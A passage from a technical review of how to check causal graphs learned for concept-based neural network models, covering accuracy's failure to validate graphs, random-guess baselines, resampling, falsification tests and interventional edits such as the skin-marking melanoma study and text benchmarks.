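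The large error counts for the language model alone are weaker evidence than they look. In Asia, it found all eight true arrows, and all 13 of its errors were extra ones. The question is whether changing one concept changes another, and the correct answer is also yes for indirect causes. For example, smoking causes breathlessness in this network, but only through bronchitis and cancer. Asia has ten pairs of concepts in which one causes the other only indirectly, so answering every question correctly would still add ten false arrows.

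A language model can reasonably rely on remembered research to direct arrows between well-studied concepts, as a doctor does when directing an arrow from smoking to cancer. But this doesn't help researchers estimate the model's error rate on new concepts, such as the seven findings in a hospital's own reports. For that, they would need to test it on networks published after its training ended, or on invented networks with matching documents. De Felice and colleagues report neither test.

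Their experiment with coloured digits is a partial substitute. They coloured all the odd digits in the training images green, so GES connected colour with parity (whether the digit is odd or even). The language model removed the connection. The model cannot have memorised a published graph of this invented dataset, but the test is very easy because it requires only the knowledge that colour does not make a number odd.

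### Why accuracy does not validate a graph

De Felice and colleagues prove that C²BM is a *universal approximator* whatever its graph, meaning that it can match any function from images to outputs as closely as an ordinary neural network can. The proof relies on the weights, which can be any function of the image x. If a concept V has one parent P, the model computes V = θ(x) × P, so it can produce any desired value h(x) by learning the weight θ(x) = h(x)/P, provided P is not zero. If V has several parents, the model can give all but one a weight of zero.

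Suppose someone gives the model a wrong graph for the digits, with an arrow from colour to parity but none from number to parity. A positive parity score means "odd".

| Image | Colour score | Weight for this image | Parity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| green 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| red 7 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| green 4 | 2 | −3 | −6 |
| red 4 | −2 | 3 | −6 |

The model gets every answer right, even though the only concept with an edge to parity in the graph is colour, which is irrelevant to parity. The network that sets the weights identifies the digit and outputs whatever weight gives the right answer. A user who looked at the graph would wrongly conclude that the model uses colour to determine parity.

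De Felice and colleagues confirmed this by randomly reversing, adding or removing arrows in their graphs. They also flattened the graphs so that every concept pointed directly to the output. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| | Asia | Sachs | Insurance | Alarm | Hailfinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of arrows altered | 71.8 | 65.1 | 67.2 | 61.9 | 74.0 |
| 100% of arrows altered | 70.2 | 65.0 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 72.4 |
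| Completely flattened | 71.1 | 64.9 | 64.7 | 61.3 | 72.9 |

The differences are mostly within the margin of error. De Felice and colleagues present this as robustness, which it is for someone who only needs predictions, but it also means that accuracy is almost no help in judging whether the graph is right. In another test, C²BM did equally well with the learned graph and the true one, which they take as evidence of the learned graph's quality, but a graph with every arrow altered would have passed that test too.

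Accuracy can depend on the graph if the model cannot bypass it. Kalampalikis and colleagues trained models on the clothing pictures with only eight concepts, which are too few to tell a T-shirt from a pullover. A classifier given the correct concepts reached only 60 per cent. CREAM without its side channel scored 57.1 per cent, as expected if it uses only the concepts. A standard bottleneck model scored 91.2 per cent, which is possible only through leakage, meaning that its predicted concepts carried extra information. Choosing between these two models by accuracy would therefore favour the standard one, even though its concepts do not properly explain its predictions. With the side channel switched on, CREAM reached 92.4 per cent.

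In a model without leakage or a side channel, a large drop in accuracy after removing an arrow shows that the arrow carried useful information. The arrow may still not be causal, because a concept that correlates strongly with the true label also improves predictions.

Corrections are a somewhat better test than accuracy. De Felice and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values and found that C²BM's predictions for concepts further along the graph improved more than those of other models. A graph with arrows between unrelated concepts would not produce this benefit. But the test still provides little evidence about the direction of the arrows. In the 1,000 invented bird photographs, correcting pattern helps to predict colour exactly as much as correcting colour helps to predict pattern, so a graph with either arrow would pass. De Felice and colleagues also score only the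 concepts downstream of each correction, which leaves out the cases where a causal model fails to use the information a correction provides.

### A readable graph and a true one

Besides causal reliability, De Felice and colleagues define *causal transparency*, meaning that a user can understand the causal structure of a model's decisions. A model can have one property without the other. For example, CREAM predicts whether a person in a photograph is smiling partly from high cheekbones. The arrow from cheekbones to smiling correctly describes the model's computation, but on a real face, smiling lifts the cheeks.

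Even transparency is hard to guarantee when a network can set the weights from the whole image. After De Felice and colleagues trained C²BM on the digits with green odd numbers, its graph correctly had no arrow from colour to parity. But the model's encoder had learned to rely on colour, which the graph did not show, so the model made the same mistake as the others when the colours were reversed in the test images. Correcting the predicted number raised its accuracy to about 90 per cent, more than for any other model, so the graph helped once a person supplied the right concept.

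The same gap affects a test of fairness. De Felice and colleagues invented a biased hiring rule for the face photographs, in which attractiveness influences whether someone counts as qualified, which influences whether they should be hired. Once they fixed "qualified", changing the concept "attractive" had no effect on C²BM's hiring decision, while it still changed the decisions of standard models by 12 to 22 percentage points. C²BM's decision didn't change because fixing "qualified" blocks the graph's only path from "attractive" to the decision. This result covers only changes to the predicted concept. The network that sets the weights still takes the photograph as input, so it could respond to attractiveness in the face.

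Making the graph match real-world causes can also remove the explanation. C²BM computes its output only from concepts that cause the true label, directly or indirectly. This suits a label like breathlessness, which other conditions in the graph cause. But some labels cause their concepts, as when pneumonia causes fluid in the lung or a bird's species causes its wing pattern. If all the recorded concepts are effects of the label, the correct graph has no arrows into the label, and C²BM predicts it straight from the image with an ordinary neural network. Chen and Zhao avoid this case by assuming that the label causes none of the concepts, which they call natural for bottleneck models. For many diagnoses, a designer therefore has to choose between arrows that run from the disease to its signs, as in reality, and arrows that run from the signs to the model's output.

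## Checking a learned graph without experiments

A bottleneck model can predict well with almost any graph, so its accuracy doesn't show that the arrows are correct. Developers of search algorithms usually simulate data from a known graph and count the mistakes in the recovered graph, but an auditor has no true graph of the network to compare with. A good fit to the observational data isn't enough either, because Markov equivalent graphs fit equally well. Checks that use only observational data therefore look for contradictions that would reveal errors in the graph, though a graph that passes them may still be wrong.

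### Scores that need the true graph

In the invented shop example, the true graph is phone → length ← price and length → Ŷ. Suppose a search returns length → price, length → Ŷ and phone → Ŷ. The *structural Hamming distance* (SHD) is the number of connections to add, delete or reverse to reach the true graph. Robeer and colleagues list SHD alongside scores for *adjacencies*, which ignore direction, and for arrowheads.

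| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| SHD | 1 missing + 1 extra + 1 reversed | 3 |
| Adjacency precision | 2 correct of 3 learned | 0.67 |
| Adjacency recall | 2 found of 3 true | 0.67 |
| Arrowhead precision | 1 correct of 3 learned | 0.33 |
| Arrowhead recall | 1 found of 3 true | 0.33 |

The SHD weights every mistake equally, regardless of what an auditor would conclude from it. Here, the extra arrow would lead an auditor to think that the network reacts to the device itself, and the reversed arrow would lead them to miss the effect that price has on the output through length.

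Random guessing can also produce high scores. *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* (Petersen, 2024) gives an example in which the true graph has five variables and eight of the ten possible connections. A random graph with seven connections gets six of them right, so its adjacency precision is 0.86 (six of seven) and its recall is 0.75 (six of eight). These were also the median scores of 1,000 such random graphs. On average, the precision of a guess equals the share of all pairs of variables that the true graph connects, and its recall equals the share that the guess connects. The number of correct connections follows the hypergeometric distribution, which implies that 53 per cent of random graphs with seven connections would do at least as well as the one in the example.

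Graphs of concepts are likely to be dense, so random guesses are more often right. Seven X-ray findings and an output form 28 pairs. If 14 of these pairs are truly connected and a search returns 14 connections, choosing 14 pairs at random would get seven right on average. The search would need to get at least ten right to beat guessing at the 0.05 level.

Random graphs can also serve as a baseline for the SHD. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) compares each graph its algorithm learns with a random graph that has the same number of arrows, and the algorithm does much better on simulated data. This baseline is easy to beat, even with a graph that has no arrows. If the true graph has ten variables and 20 arrows, a random graph with 20 arrows has an average SHD of about 27, while a graph with no arrows has an SHD of 20.

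### Resampling

When the true graph is unknown, the most common check is to repeat the search on resampled data and count how often each edge appears. An edge that depends on a few unusual photographs will appear in some replicates but not others. Sani and colleagues call this frequency only a rough measure of confidence. The check cannot detect errors that every replicate shares.

The simulation with shapes can illustrate this. Triangles have no effect on the output, but horizontal bars influence both triangles and the output. Suppose an auditor has recorded only triangles, vertical bars and the output for 2,000 images, and uses an algorithm that assumes there are no hidden common causes. The algorithm can delete the connection between triangles and the output only if the two look independent, either overall or given vertical bars.

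| Test of triangles and output | Expected χ² | Needed for dependence at the 0.005 level |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | about 330 | 7.9 |
| Given vertical bars | about 115 | 10.6 |

Resampling changes these statistics far too little to bring either below its threshold. The connection will therefore appear in all 100 replicates, and the output constraint will orient it as triangles → Ŷ each time, giving the false arrow an edge frequency of 100 per cent. Collecting more images would make it even more stable under resampling. A high edge frequency shows that another sample from the same source would probably give the same edge, but the source may violate the algorithm's assumptions.

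Bootstrap replicates also exaggerate weak connections. Each replicate keeps the chance correlations in the original data and adds new ones. For two independent yes-or-no variables, the χ² statistic therefore averages about twice what it should. A test at the 0.05 level will connect about 17 per cent of independent pairs instead of 5 per cent, so an edge frequency of 15 or 20 per cent is no evidence of a connection. Robeer and colleagues drew 80 per cent of the comments without replacement, which avoids this problem. But any two of their samples share about 80 per cent of their comments, so a chance correlation in the original data will appear in most of them.

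### Testing the independences a graph implies

Every missing connection in a DAG implies an independence, which an auditor can test on data that the search did not use. A common test checks whether each variable is independent of the variables it does not affect, given its direct causes. If the test finds a dependence, the graph may lack a connection.

Tests of the independences a graph implies cannot detect unnecessary arrows, because a graph that connects every pair of variables implies no independences and passes automatically. They also cannot distinguish between Markov equivalent graphs. Held-out images from the same hospital are affected by any hidden causes and case selection that affected the images used in the search.

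It is hard to know how many failed tests to tolerate. A graph with 27 variables and 50 connections has 301 missing connections. With one test for each at the 0.05 level, about 15 would fail even if the graph were right. With a small held-out sample, a badly wrong graph could pass. For the 55 test images in the X-ray study, a test at the 0.01 level detects only correlations above about 0.35.

Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, tested the independences implied by three graphs that experts accept or that follow from a system's design. At the 0.05 level, 8 per cent failed for a network of signalling proteins, 22 per cent for a set of cloud services and 50 per cent for the characteristics of cars. A simple count of failures would have rejected all three graphs, though hidden causes and unreliable tests can both produce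 them.

*How PC-based Methods Err* proposes a less demanding check, which compares the finished graph with the tests already run during the search. In one example, X affects Y directly and also through Z and W, and the two effects cancel. PC finds X and Y independent and deletes the edge between them, but it keeps the chain X – Z – W – Y, which implies that they are dependent. This contradiction between the test result and the graph shows that there is an error.

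The check can miss errors caused by weak effects. In the chain A → B → C, let B equal 0.2 times A plus noise, and C equal 0.2 times B plus noise, where A and both noise terms have variance 1. The correlation between A and C is about 0.04. With 1,000 inputs, a test at the 0.05 level will miss it about three times in four. When it does, PC treats A and C as independent without conditioning on B, and draws A → B ← C. This graph agrees with every test PC ran. A test of A and C given B would contradict it, but PC skips that test because it has already deleted the edge between A and C. Conservative versions of PC run this test.

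The mistake can also affect conclusions about the model, because an arrowhead at B is one of the conditions for FCI to label B a definite cause of the output. Missing a weak correlation between two concepts can therefore change a third concept's label from possible cause to definite cause.

### Comparing a graph with shuffled copies

Eulig and colleagues compare a graph's failure count with the counts for copies that have the same shape but shuffled variable names. A failure is an implied independence that does not hold in the data. The p-value is the share of copies with no more failures than the original. If it is above 0.05, the graph is not significantly better than a random assignment of names, and the test counts it as falsified. A graph that passes is "corroborated (but not verified)".

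The procedure also calculates the share of shuffled copies that are Markov equivalent to the original. If that share is above 0.05, independence tests cannot distinguish the graph from too many of its copies, and the procedure neither falsifies nor corroborates it. This happens easily with small graphs. In the shop example, the four variables can be assigned to the graph's nodes in 24 ways, and swapping phone and price leaves the true graph unchanged. The share is therefore 2/24, or 8.3 per cent, which is above the threshold.

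The test also cannot assess the standard bottleneck graph when the graph has seven concepts. Every arrow points to the output, so any shuffle that leaves the output in place gives the same graph. One shuffle in eight (12.5 per cent) does this, so the test is inconclusive even if the data contradict all 21 independences that the graph implies between concepts.

A larger graph may score better than its shuffled copies for reasons that have little to do with the model. In the bird data, 325 of the 351 pairs consist of two attributes, so a graph could pass because its connections between attributes are mostly right, even if its arrows into the output are wrong. An auditor could make the comparison more relevant to the model by keeping the graph of the concepts fixed and shuffling only which concepts point to the output.

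Eulig and colleagues tried the test on graphs with deliberate errors. In simulations, it rejected graphs in every setting once the number of errors reached 1.5 times the number of true arrows. On the three real datasets, errors equal to half the number of true arrows were enough for rejection. They warn against relying on the test for learned graphs. An algorithm such as PC builds its graph to match certain independences, so only independences that it did not use, and that do not follow from those it did, can be evidence for the graph.

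### Learning graphs from different lists of concepts

Instead of resampling the inputs, *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) keeps them fixed and runs a causal discovery algorithm on different subsets of the concepts. It then checks whether a single causal model could account for all the resulting graphs. For example, PC might return colour → pattern ← tail shape from one list of bird attributes and pattern → colour ← beak length from another. At least one of these graphs must be wrong, but each could still be stable under resampling if the conflict comes from effects that cancel.

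Faller and colleagues turned such conflicts into a score and tested it on 100 simulated datasets, using an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. Graphs with more conflicts tended to have a higher SHD, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for the density of the true graph. When they used the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm, the chosen setting was at least as good as the other in 72 per cent of the datasets. By their figures, choosing at random would have achieved this in about 52 per cent.

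An algorithm can produce consistent graphs across subsets of variables without learning anything about causes. Faller and colleagues describe one that sorts variables by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each one is, and then joins every pair with both an arrow and a hidden common cause. Its graphs never conflict, whatever the data. A method that points arrows from lower variance to higher variance would likewise give the arrow between two variables the same direction in every subset.

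The false arrow from triangles to the output can also pass this check. An algorithm that assumes there are no hidden causes will draw the arrow when given only triangles and the output, and will draw it again when vertical bars are added. Adding circles would expose the problem, because with enough data the algorithm would draw an arrow from circles to the output when given the full list, but not when triangles are left out. The check therefore depends, as FCI does, on the auditor having recorded a suitable concept.

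When the full graph conflicts with the graph learned from a subset of the concepts, the error may be in either one. Leaving out a concept can create a hidden common cause, so we should expect conflicts from any algorithm that assumes there are no hidden common causes. Faller and colleagues give no threshold for how much conflict should lead someone to reject a result.

Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*, check a causal discovery algorithm by testing its predictions. They choose two variables and learn one graph without the first and another without the second. They then use these graphs to predict how the two variables are related, without using joint observations of the two. The threshold is the performance of a baseline that uses no causal information, which the algorithm should exceed.

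With the 1,000 bird photographs, the two variables could be colour and output. If the graphs imply that pattern accounts for all the dependence between them, the prediction for brown wings is

P(sparrow | brown) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

which matches the recorded share. If annotators had mislabelled 10 per cent of the patterns at random, the same calculation would give about 65 per cent. The mismatch would show that the recorded pattern does not account for all the dependence. However, Markov equivalent graphs give the same prediction, so a success does not settle whether colour affects the output. Schkoda and colleagues found that prediction errors were correlated with errors in the graph, but only in simulations.

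### Changing the algorithm or its settings

Auditors can also compare the graphs that different algorithms learn from the same data. If a concept causes the output in one graph but not in another, at least one of the graphs must be wrong. Robeer and colleagues based their stability score on InterVal, which keeps the edges shared by several algorithms' graphs and uses them in place of the true graph.

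Agreement between algorithms is less informative because they often share assumptions. In the simulation with shapes, PC and GES would both draw the false arrow from triangles to the output, so that arrow would win a majority vote over FCI's correct answer. It is more useful to look for arrows that appear under PC or GES but have a circle or a second arrowhead under FCI, because those arrows depend on assuming no hidden common causes.

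Repeating the search at several significance levels identifies connections that only just pass the tests, but it does not identify strong associations that are not causal. In the X-ray data, the choice of controls can connect a finding to the output even if the finding has no effect on the network. If the network were always right, such a finding would need to appear in only four of the 120 pneumonia images to pass at the 0.05 level and 11 to pass at the 0.001 level, so common findings would pass at both.

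Repeating the search with a different list of concepts can also test the graph. In the bird study, back colour and upper-part colour may have hidden an effect of wing colour, and a search without them would help to check this. Removing one concept at a time also shows what can happen when a relevant concept is missing. If horizontal bars were on the list, removing them would make a connection appear between triangles and the output. These tests show how sensitive the graph is to the recorded concepts, but a concept that nobody recorded could have a larger effect on it than any of them.

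### Control concepts

A negative control is a variable that the auditor knows cannot affect the output. The simplest is a random concept, made by shuffling the labels of a real one. If repeated searches connect such concepts with the output at a rate above the significance level, the tests are unreliable, perhaps because too many cells are nearly empty. But shuffling also removes the effect of any hidden common cause on the labels, so a random concept cannot reveal the kind of error that produced the arrow from triangles.

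A better control is related to the true label but comes too late to affect the input. For example, a prescription for antibiotics cannot change an X-ray taken the day before. Suppose half the patients have pneumonia, and doctors who have not seen the network's output prescribe antibiotics to 90 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 10 per cent of those without it. If the network classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly, it will output "pneumonia" for 74 per cent of treated patients and 26 per cent of untreated ones.

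A search that returns antibiotics → Ŷ is definitely wrong. FCI may instead return antibiotics o→ Ŷ, which is not an error. But that edge would still count towards Sani and colleagues' edge stability, and it could appear in every replicate. If antibiotics scored as high as fluid in the lung, the auditor would have little reason to treat fluid's score as evidence of an effect.

### Expert judgement

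Experts can often judge connections between concepts, because those connections describe the world. For example, a doctor knows that a drug prescribed after an X-ray did not reduce the fluid seen in that X-ray.

Doctors may know the causes and signs of a disease, but they don't have comparable knowledge of what a particular network responds to. An audit is most valuable when the network relies on something it shouldn't, such as the sea behind a gull, and an expert who rejects surprising arrows will discard those findings. An expert is just as likely to accept a wrong graph because it looks sensible. If the network's predictions are close to the true labels, the search might mostly recover the causes and signs of the disease. A doctor would then find its graph more sensible than a correct graph of a flawed network.

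Auditors can reduce this circularity by asking experts to list impossible connections between concepts before the search, and by hiding the arrows into the model's output when the experts review the learned graph. The experts can then find errors in the connections between concepts, which they understand, without also deciding how the model should behave.

### Real data with a partly known graph

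A few real datasets come with a reference graph. The best known, published by Sachs and colleagues in 2005, contains measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells. Eulig and colleagues used 853 cells from it and a consensus graph with 19 arrows, while De Felice and colleagues used a version of the graph with 17. Schkoda and colleagues note that later research has challenged the reference graph, so a high SHD on these data may partly reflect errors in the reference.

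The consensus graph passed the shuffling test with a p-value of 0.031, so it would have failed at the 0.01 level. A graph from LiNGAM also passed, but graphs from NOTEARS and from CAM, a method that allows non-linear effects, were not significantly better than their shuffled copies. Faller and colleagues report that every algorithm they tried did quite poorly on these data compared with simulated data. To do better than guessing at the 0.05 level, a learned graph with 19 connections would need to include at least ten of the 19 true ones, ignoring direction.

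De Felice and colleagues simulated records from the 17-arrow version of the graph, and GES found all of its connections. Those records had no hidden causes or measurement errors, so success on simulated records from a realistic graph is weak evidence that a method will succeed on real measurements from the same system.

Physical devices offer a more reliable reference, because their builders know how the parts affect one another. The Causal Chambers of Gamella and colleagues are two such devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel controlled by computer. *How PC-based Methods Err* cites the group's 2025 results as evidence that several discovery algorithms perform poorly on real physical systems. It also cites a 2025 study of flood causes in which algorithms related to PC missed some important mechanisms even with very large samples.

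These error rates don't carry over directly to concept data. Auditors have one advantage, since the output constraint rules out reversed arrows at the output. But concepts usually have a few categories instead of continuous values, their labels contain human errors, and nobody knows whether the list of concepts is complete. The large comparisons published in 2025 and 2026 used simulated variables instead of human labels. These include the comparisons by Yi and colleagues and those in the paper that introduced random graphs as a baseline for its new algorithm.

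An auditor can build a more realistic benchmark by calculating an artificial output from the concept labels with a rule they choose, then running the same search and checking whether the graph recovers the rule. This keeps the real dependences between concepts, the rare combinations and the selection of cases. If the search includes every concept in the rule, the rule should include some randomness, because otherwise those concepts would determine the output exactly. The auditor can also leave one of them out of the search to imitate a missing concept. The benchmark does not cover labelling errors, because the artificial output depends on the labels and not on the image.

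In the X-ray data, the auditor could set an artificial output to "yes" whenever the report mentions infiltration, then remove infiltration from the list. Because the choice of controls makes the findings depend on one another, FCI could then return fluid as a possible cause of the output, even though the rule doesn't use fluid. The auditor would see from this error that there is a problem.

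## Checking a learned graph by changing the input

An auditor who can send inputs to a model can change one concept in a photograph and compare the model's outputs before and after. The model is the same function both times, so any difference in the output comes from the change to the photograph. Hidden common causes do not distort the result, because the auditor sets the concept regardless of what would normally cause it. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that simulated interventions may be more informative than observational data, and say their approach could use a mix of the two, though they did not try this.

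Querying the model can check only part of a learned graph, because it tests arrows into the model's output and not arrows between concepts. Whether smoking causes coughing, for example, is a fact about patients that querying the model cannot establish.

### Why an auditor may be unable to run the test

Some auditors have only a file of past predictions. Others can query the model but have no valid way to edit the concept. For example, erasing a cloudy patch from an X-ray requires painting in the lung tissue it hid. Individual pixels are easy to alter, but Sani and colleagues point out that the effects of pixels do not translate into effects of concepts, because the relationship between the two is complex and unknown.

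*OCCAM* (2026) presents a method that only needs to query the model. It removes one concept at a time from an image and records how the class scores change. However, an image with something missing may look unlike anything in the training data, and the scores may change for that reason rather than because the concept is gone. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes this problem and uses random deletion of the same number of items as a control.

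Image generators can make more natural edits, but they also learn which concepts tend to occur together in their training data. If most bicycles in the training images appear near cars, the generator may add a car when asked for a bicycle. If the model's output then changes, the auditor cannot tell whether the bicycle or the car caused the change. For a concept such as wing colour, whose recorded values each cover several colours, the auditor also has to decide which edit counts as the intervention.

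### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the quantity that such experiments estimate. For a concept Z that is present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

E[f(X) | do(Z = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(Z = 0)].

The effect is an average over inputs, so it depends on the process that generates them as well as on the model f. Pasting a car into finished photographs is one such process, and photographing streets where cars are already present is another.

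The two processes differ in whether other concepts respond. If they do, the result is the concept's *total effect*. If the auditor holds them fixed, the result is a *direct effect*, the part that does not pass through the other concepts. In the simulation with shapes, a vertical bar has a total effect of 72 percentage points on the output if horizontal bars respond to it, and an average direct effect of 42 points if they do not.

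An edit can therefore seem to contradict a correct graph. In the invented shop example, writing on a phone may affect the output by making reviews shorter. Adding "sent from my phone" to a finished review while keeping its length the same would not change the output. This result is consistent with the learned graph, which has no edge between phone and output, but it does not show that the device is irrelevant.

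Even an arrow from Z to Ŷ in a PAG can be correct when the edit has no effect. Suppose Z affects the output only through another recorded concept M, and M shares a hidden cause with the output. If a test does not condition on M, Z and the output are dependent through M. If it does, they are dependent because M is a collider between Z and the hidden cause. FCI finds no set that separates them, so it keeps the edge. An arrow there correctly means that Z causes the output by some route, but an edit that changes Z and holds M fixed will not change the output.

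Estimating a concept's total effect requires knowing how the other concepts respond when it changes, and therefore the arrows between them. Bjøru and colleagues take these arrows from their causal model of faces. They generate several counterfactual images of a person and average the classifier's outputs, because the other concepts could respond in more than one way.

### Markings on skin

The most direct experiment of this kind changed the scene being photographed. Surgeons often mark suspicious skin lesions with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of whether the ink affects a melanoma detector approved in Europe as a medical device. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles) with and without markings, and also cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink. The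 counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Images | Melanomas detected, of 23 | False alarms, of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 |

Adding ink caused 41 more false alarms. The ink does not change the lesion, so its total and direct effects on the output are the same, and the result is strong evidence for an arrow from marking to output. The researchers suggest that melanomas in the training images had markings more often than moles did.

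The cropped images show that an edit can change more than the auditor intended. If cropping had only removed the ink, false alarms would have fallen to about 17, but they fell to three. Cropping must also have removed something else that misled the network, or made the lesion easier to see. An auditor who compared only the marked and cropped images would have blamed the ink for 55 false alarms instead of 41.

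The study did not estimate the effect from ordinary hospital records. Such an estimate would probably be too large, because doctors mark the lesions that worry them, and those lesions tend to look more like melanomas.

### How far association differs from intervention

Goyal and colleagues did make this comparison, on images in which they controlled how often a concept occurred with each class. In the first set, the network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was their colour, red or green. In the second, it had to tell bathrooms from showers, and the concept was an object pasted into some of the images. In the third, it sorted celebrity faces into men and women, and the concept was blonde hair. In the table, "60/40" means that 60 per cent of the images in one class and 40 per cent in the other had the concept. The association is the difference in average output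 between images with the concept and images without it.

| Concept and balance | Effect of intervention | Association | Estimate from generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar colour, 60/40 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Bar colour, 99/1 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Pasted object, 60/40 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Pasted object, 99/1 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Blonde hair, 60/40 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Blonde hair, 99/1 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

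Association overstated the effect in every row, by between 0.10 and 0.42. In the first row, even a network that classified every bar correctly and ignored colour would output "horizontal" for 60 per cent of red bars and 40 per cent of green ones, a gap of 0.20. For the faces, the effect of intervention is approximate, because another image generator changed the hair.

These gaps are not error rates for causal discovery, because the association doesn't adjust for any other variables. But if an auditor had recorded only colour and output, FCI with the output constraint would return colour o→ Ŷ for both sets of bars, even though colour had no effect in one and a large effect in the other. Changing the colour in the input would distinguish the two cases.

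Estimates from generated images came close to the true effect in this table, but a second method, which started from a real image and generated a version with the other colour, did worse. On bars where 99 per cent of one class and 50 per cent of the other were red, it estimated an effect of 0.04, when the true effect was 0.39. Goyal and colleagues recommend testing a generator on a random dummy concept, whose effect should be zero, and on the class label itself, whose effect should be large. Passing both tests does not guarantee that the estimate for any other concept is right.

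### Edited and regenerated texts

People can edit text without a generator. For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews to change the writer's opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts. Five other people labelled each text, and for 99 per cent of the edits, a majority agreed that the intended aspect had the intended value.

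The researchers then measured how such edits changed the star rating predicted by BERT, an early language model. The table compares this change with the change in the ratings people gave.

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in BERT's rating | Change in people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 stars | 1.84 stars |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

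Abraham and colleagues call the two sets of effects well aligned, but service affected BERT's predicted ratings Ŷ about 45 per cent more strongly than it affected people's ratings. A graph learned from the true ratings Y would not show this difference, because the stronger effect is present only in Ŷ.

They also tested whether explanation methods could predict the effect of each edit without seeing the edited text. A simple observational method did better than almost all the others. To make its prediction, it found another unedited review with the same four aspect labels the edited version would have, and used the model's output for that review.

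Human editors held the other aspects fixed, so this dataset measures direct effects. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for total effects. They wrote equations for how concepts influence one another and had GPT-4o turn the resulting values into nurses' interviews, patients' posts about symptoms and job applicants' statements. To create a counterfactual, they change one concept, recalculate the concepts that depend on it and regenerate the text with the same random values, writing template and background details. In one example, changing a nurse from male to female also moves her from psychiatry to intensive care.

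The table shows how well several methods predicted the effects on five language models. The error is the average of three measures of distance from the true effect, and zero is perfect. The last column shows how often a method correctly identified which of two concept changes raised a class's probability more. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
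| Similar text, judged by a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Similar text, judged by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Similar text, judged by general meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Text edited by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The first three methods are observational, and even the best of them gets about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. One easy case also lowers its average error. The model that judged similarity was a version of DeBERTa, as was one of the five models under study, for which the error was only 0.16. The average error for the other four was about 0.39.

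Some of the remaining error comes from estimating direct effects when the benchmark measures total effects. Matching on all the other predicted concepts holds fixed the ones that should change in response. This mismatch may also help explain why edits by language models do badly here, though earlier work found that they beat matching on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to language models imitating how people edit.

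Telling the editing model which concepts may respond did not solve the problem. The researchers write that this instruction worked best in a test on the job applications, but their results show a lower error for an instruction to keep every other concept fixed (0.54 against 0.57). A language model that doesn't know the equations can only guess how education should respond to a change of gender, and a bad guess may be worse than leaving education unchanged.

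The reference effects have limits too. Human checkers found only 84.7 per cent of the intended concept values in the job applications, so some interventions may not have appeared in the text. A total effect also does not show that a model responds to the concept itself. In the interviews, GPT-4o reacted more to changes in race than the other four models did, but changing a nurse's race could also change her licence, department and seniority.

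None of these benchmarks scored a graph learned by causal search. They show how far some observational estimates are from the effects of interventions, but not how often FCI draws a wrong arrow into a model's output.

### Causal Concept Graphs in GPT-2

Meherab and colleagues extracted 256 internal features from the twelfth layer of GPT-2 Medium, kept the 64 most active and fitted a linear graph to them with a method based on DAGMA. To test the graph, they took features with many outgoing arrows, set each one to zero and measured the average change in the features its arrows point to. They divided each result by the result for a random feature and averaged the ratios. They present the resulting score of 5.65, against 1.03 for a random baseline, as evidence that the graph is causal.

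The test changed features only in the fitted equations and never ran GPT-2 with an altered feature. In a linear equation, setting a feature to zero changes the prediction by the feature's value times the arrow's weight. The score therefore mostly measures weights that the search produced, on the same 300 examples per dataset that the search learned from.

The formula also inflates the ratios. A random feature with no outgoing arrows has an effect of zero. The formula replaces that zero with 0.001 before dividing, then caps the ratio at 10. If 52 per cent of the pairs hit the cap and the two features had equal effects in the rest, the score would be 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 1 = 5.68. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios hit the cap for this reason and suggest choosing random features that have outgoing arrows.

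The random baseline is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If half of the random features had no outgoing arrows, about a quarter of the comparisons between random features would reach the cap, and the baseline would be at least 2.5. The reported baseline is 1.03 on all three datasets.

Running the experiment in GPT-2 itself would be better, but a large average effect would still not confirm any single edge. Suppose a feature has ten outgoing edges, of which four are correct and six are false. If changing the feature moves the four correctly linked features by 5 units each and the other six not at all, the average effect is 2 units. That is five times the average effect of a random feature that scores 0.4 units, even though most of the edges are false. A change in a later feature may also have passed through another feature, so it does not establish a direct edge.

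To test the edge A → B, a researcher would have to change A in the running network, hold B's other direct causes fixed and measure B. Every edge in this graph would fail the test, because a transformer such as GPT-2 computes all the values in its twelfth layer from the eleventh, so no feature in the twelfth can influence another during a single pass. The arrows can only reflect what the features share from earlier layers or from the text.

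### Choosing which edits to run

Good edits are expensive, and a learned graph can help an auditor to decide which ones to make. One procedure is as follows:

1. Start with the edges marked Z o→ Ŷ, because an edit can settle what the data left open. Put first the concepts that matter most to the audit and that someone can edit cleanly.
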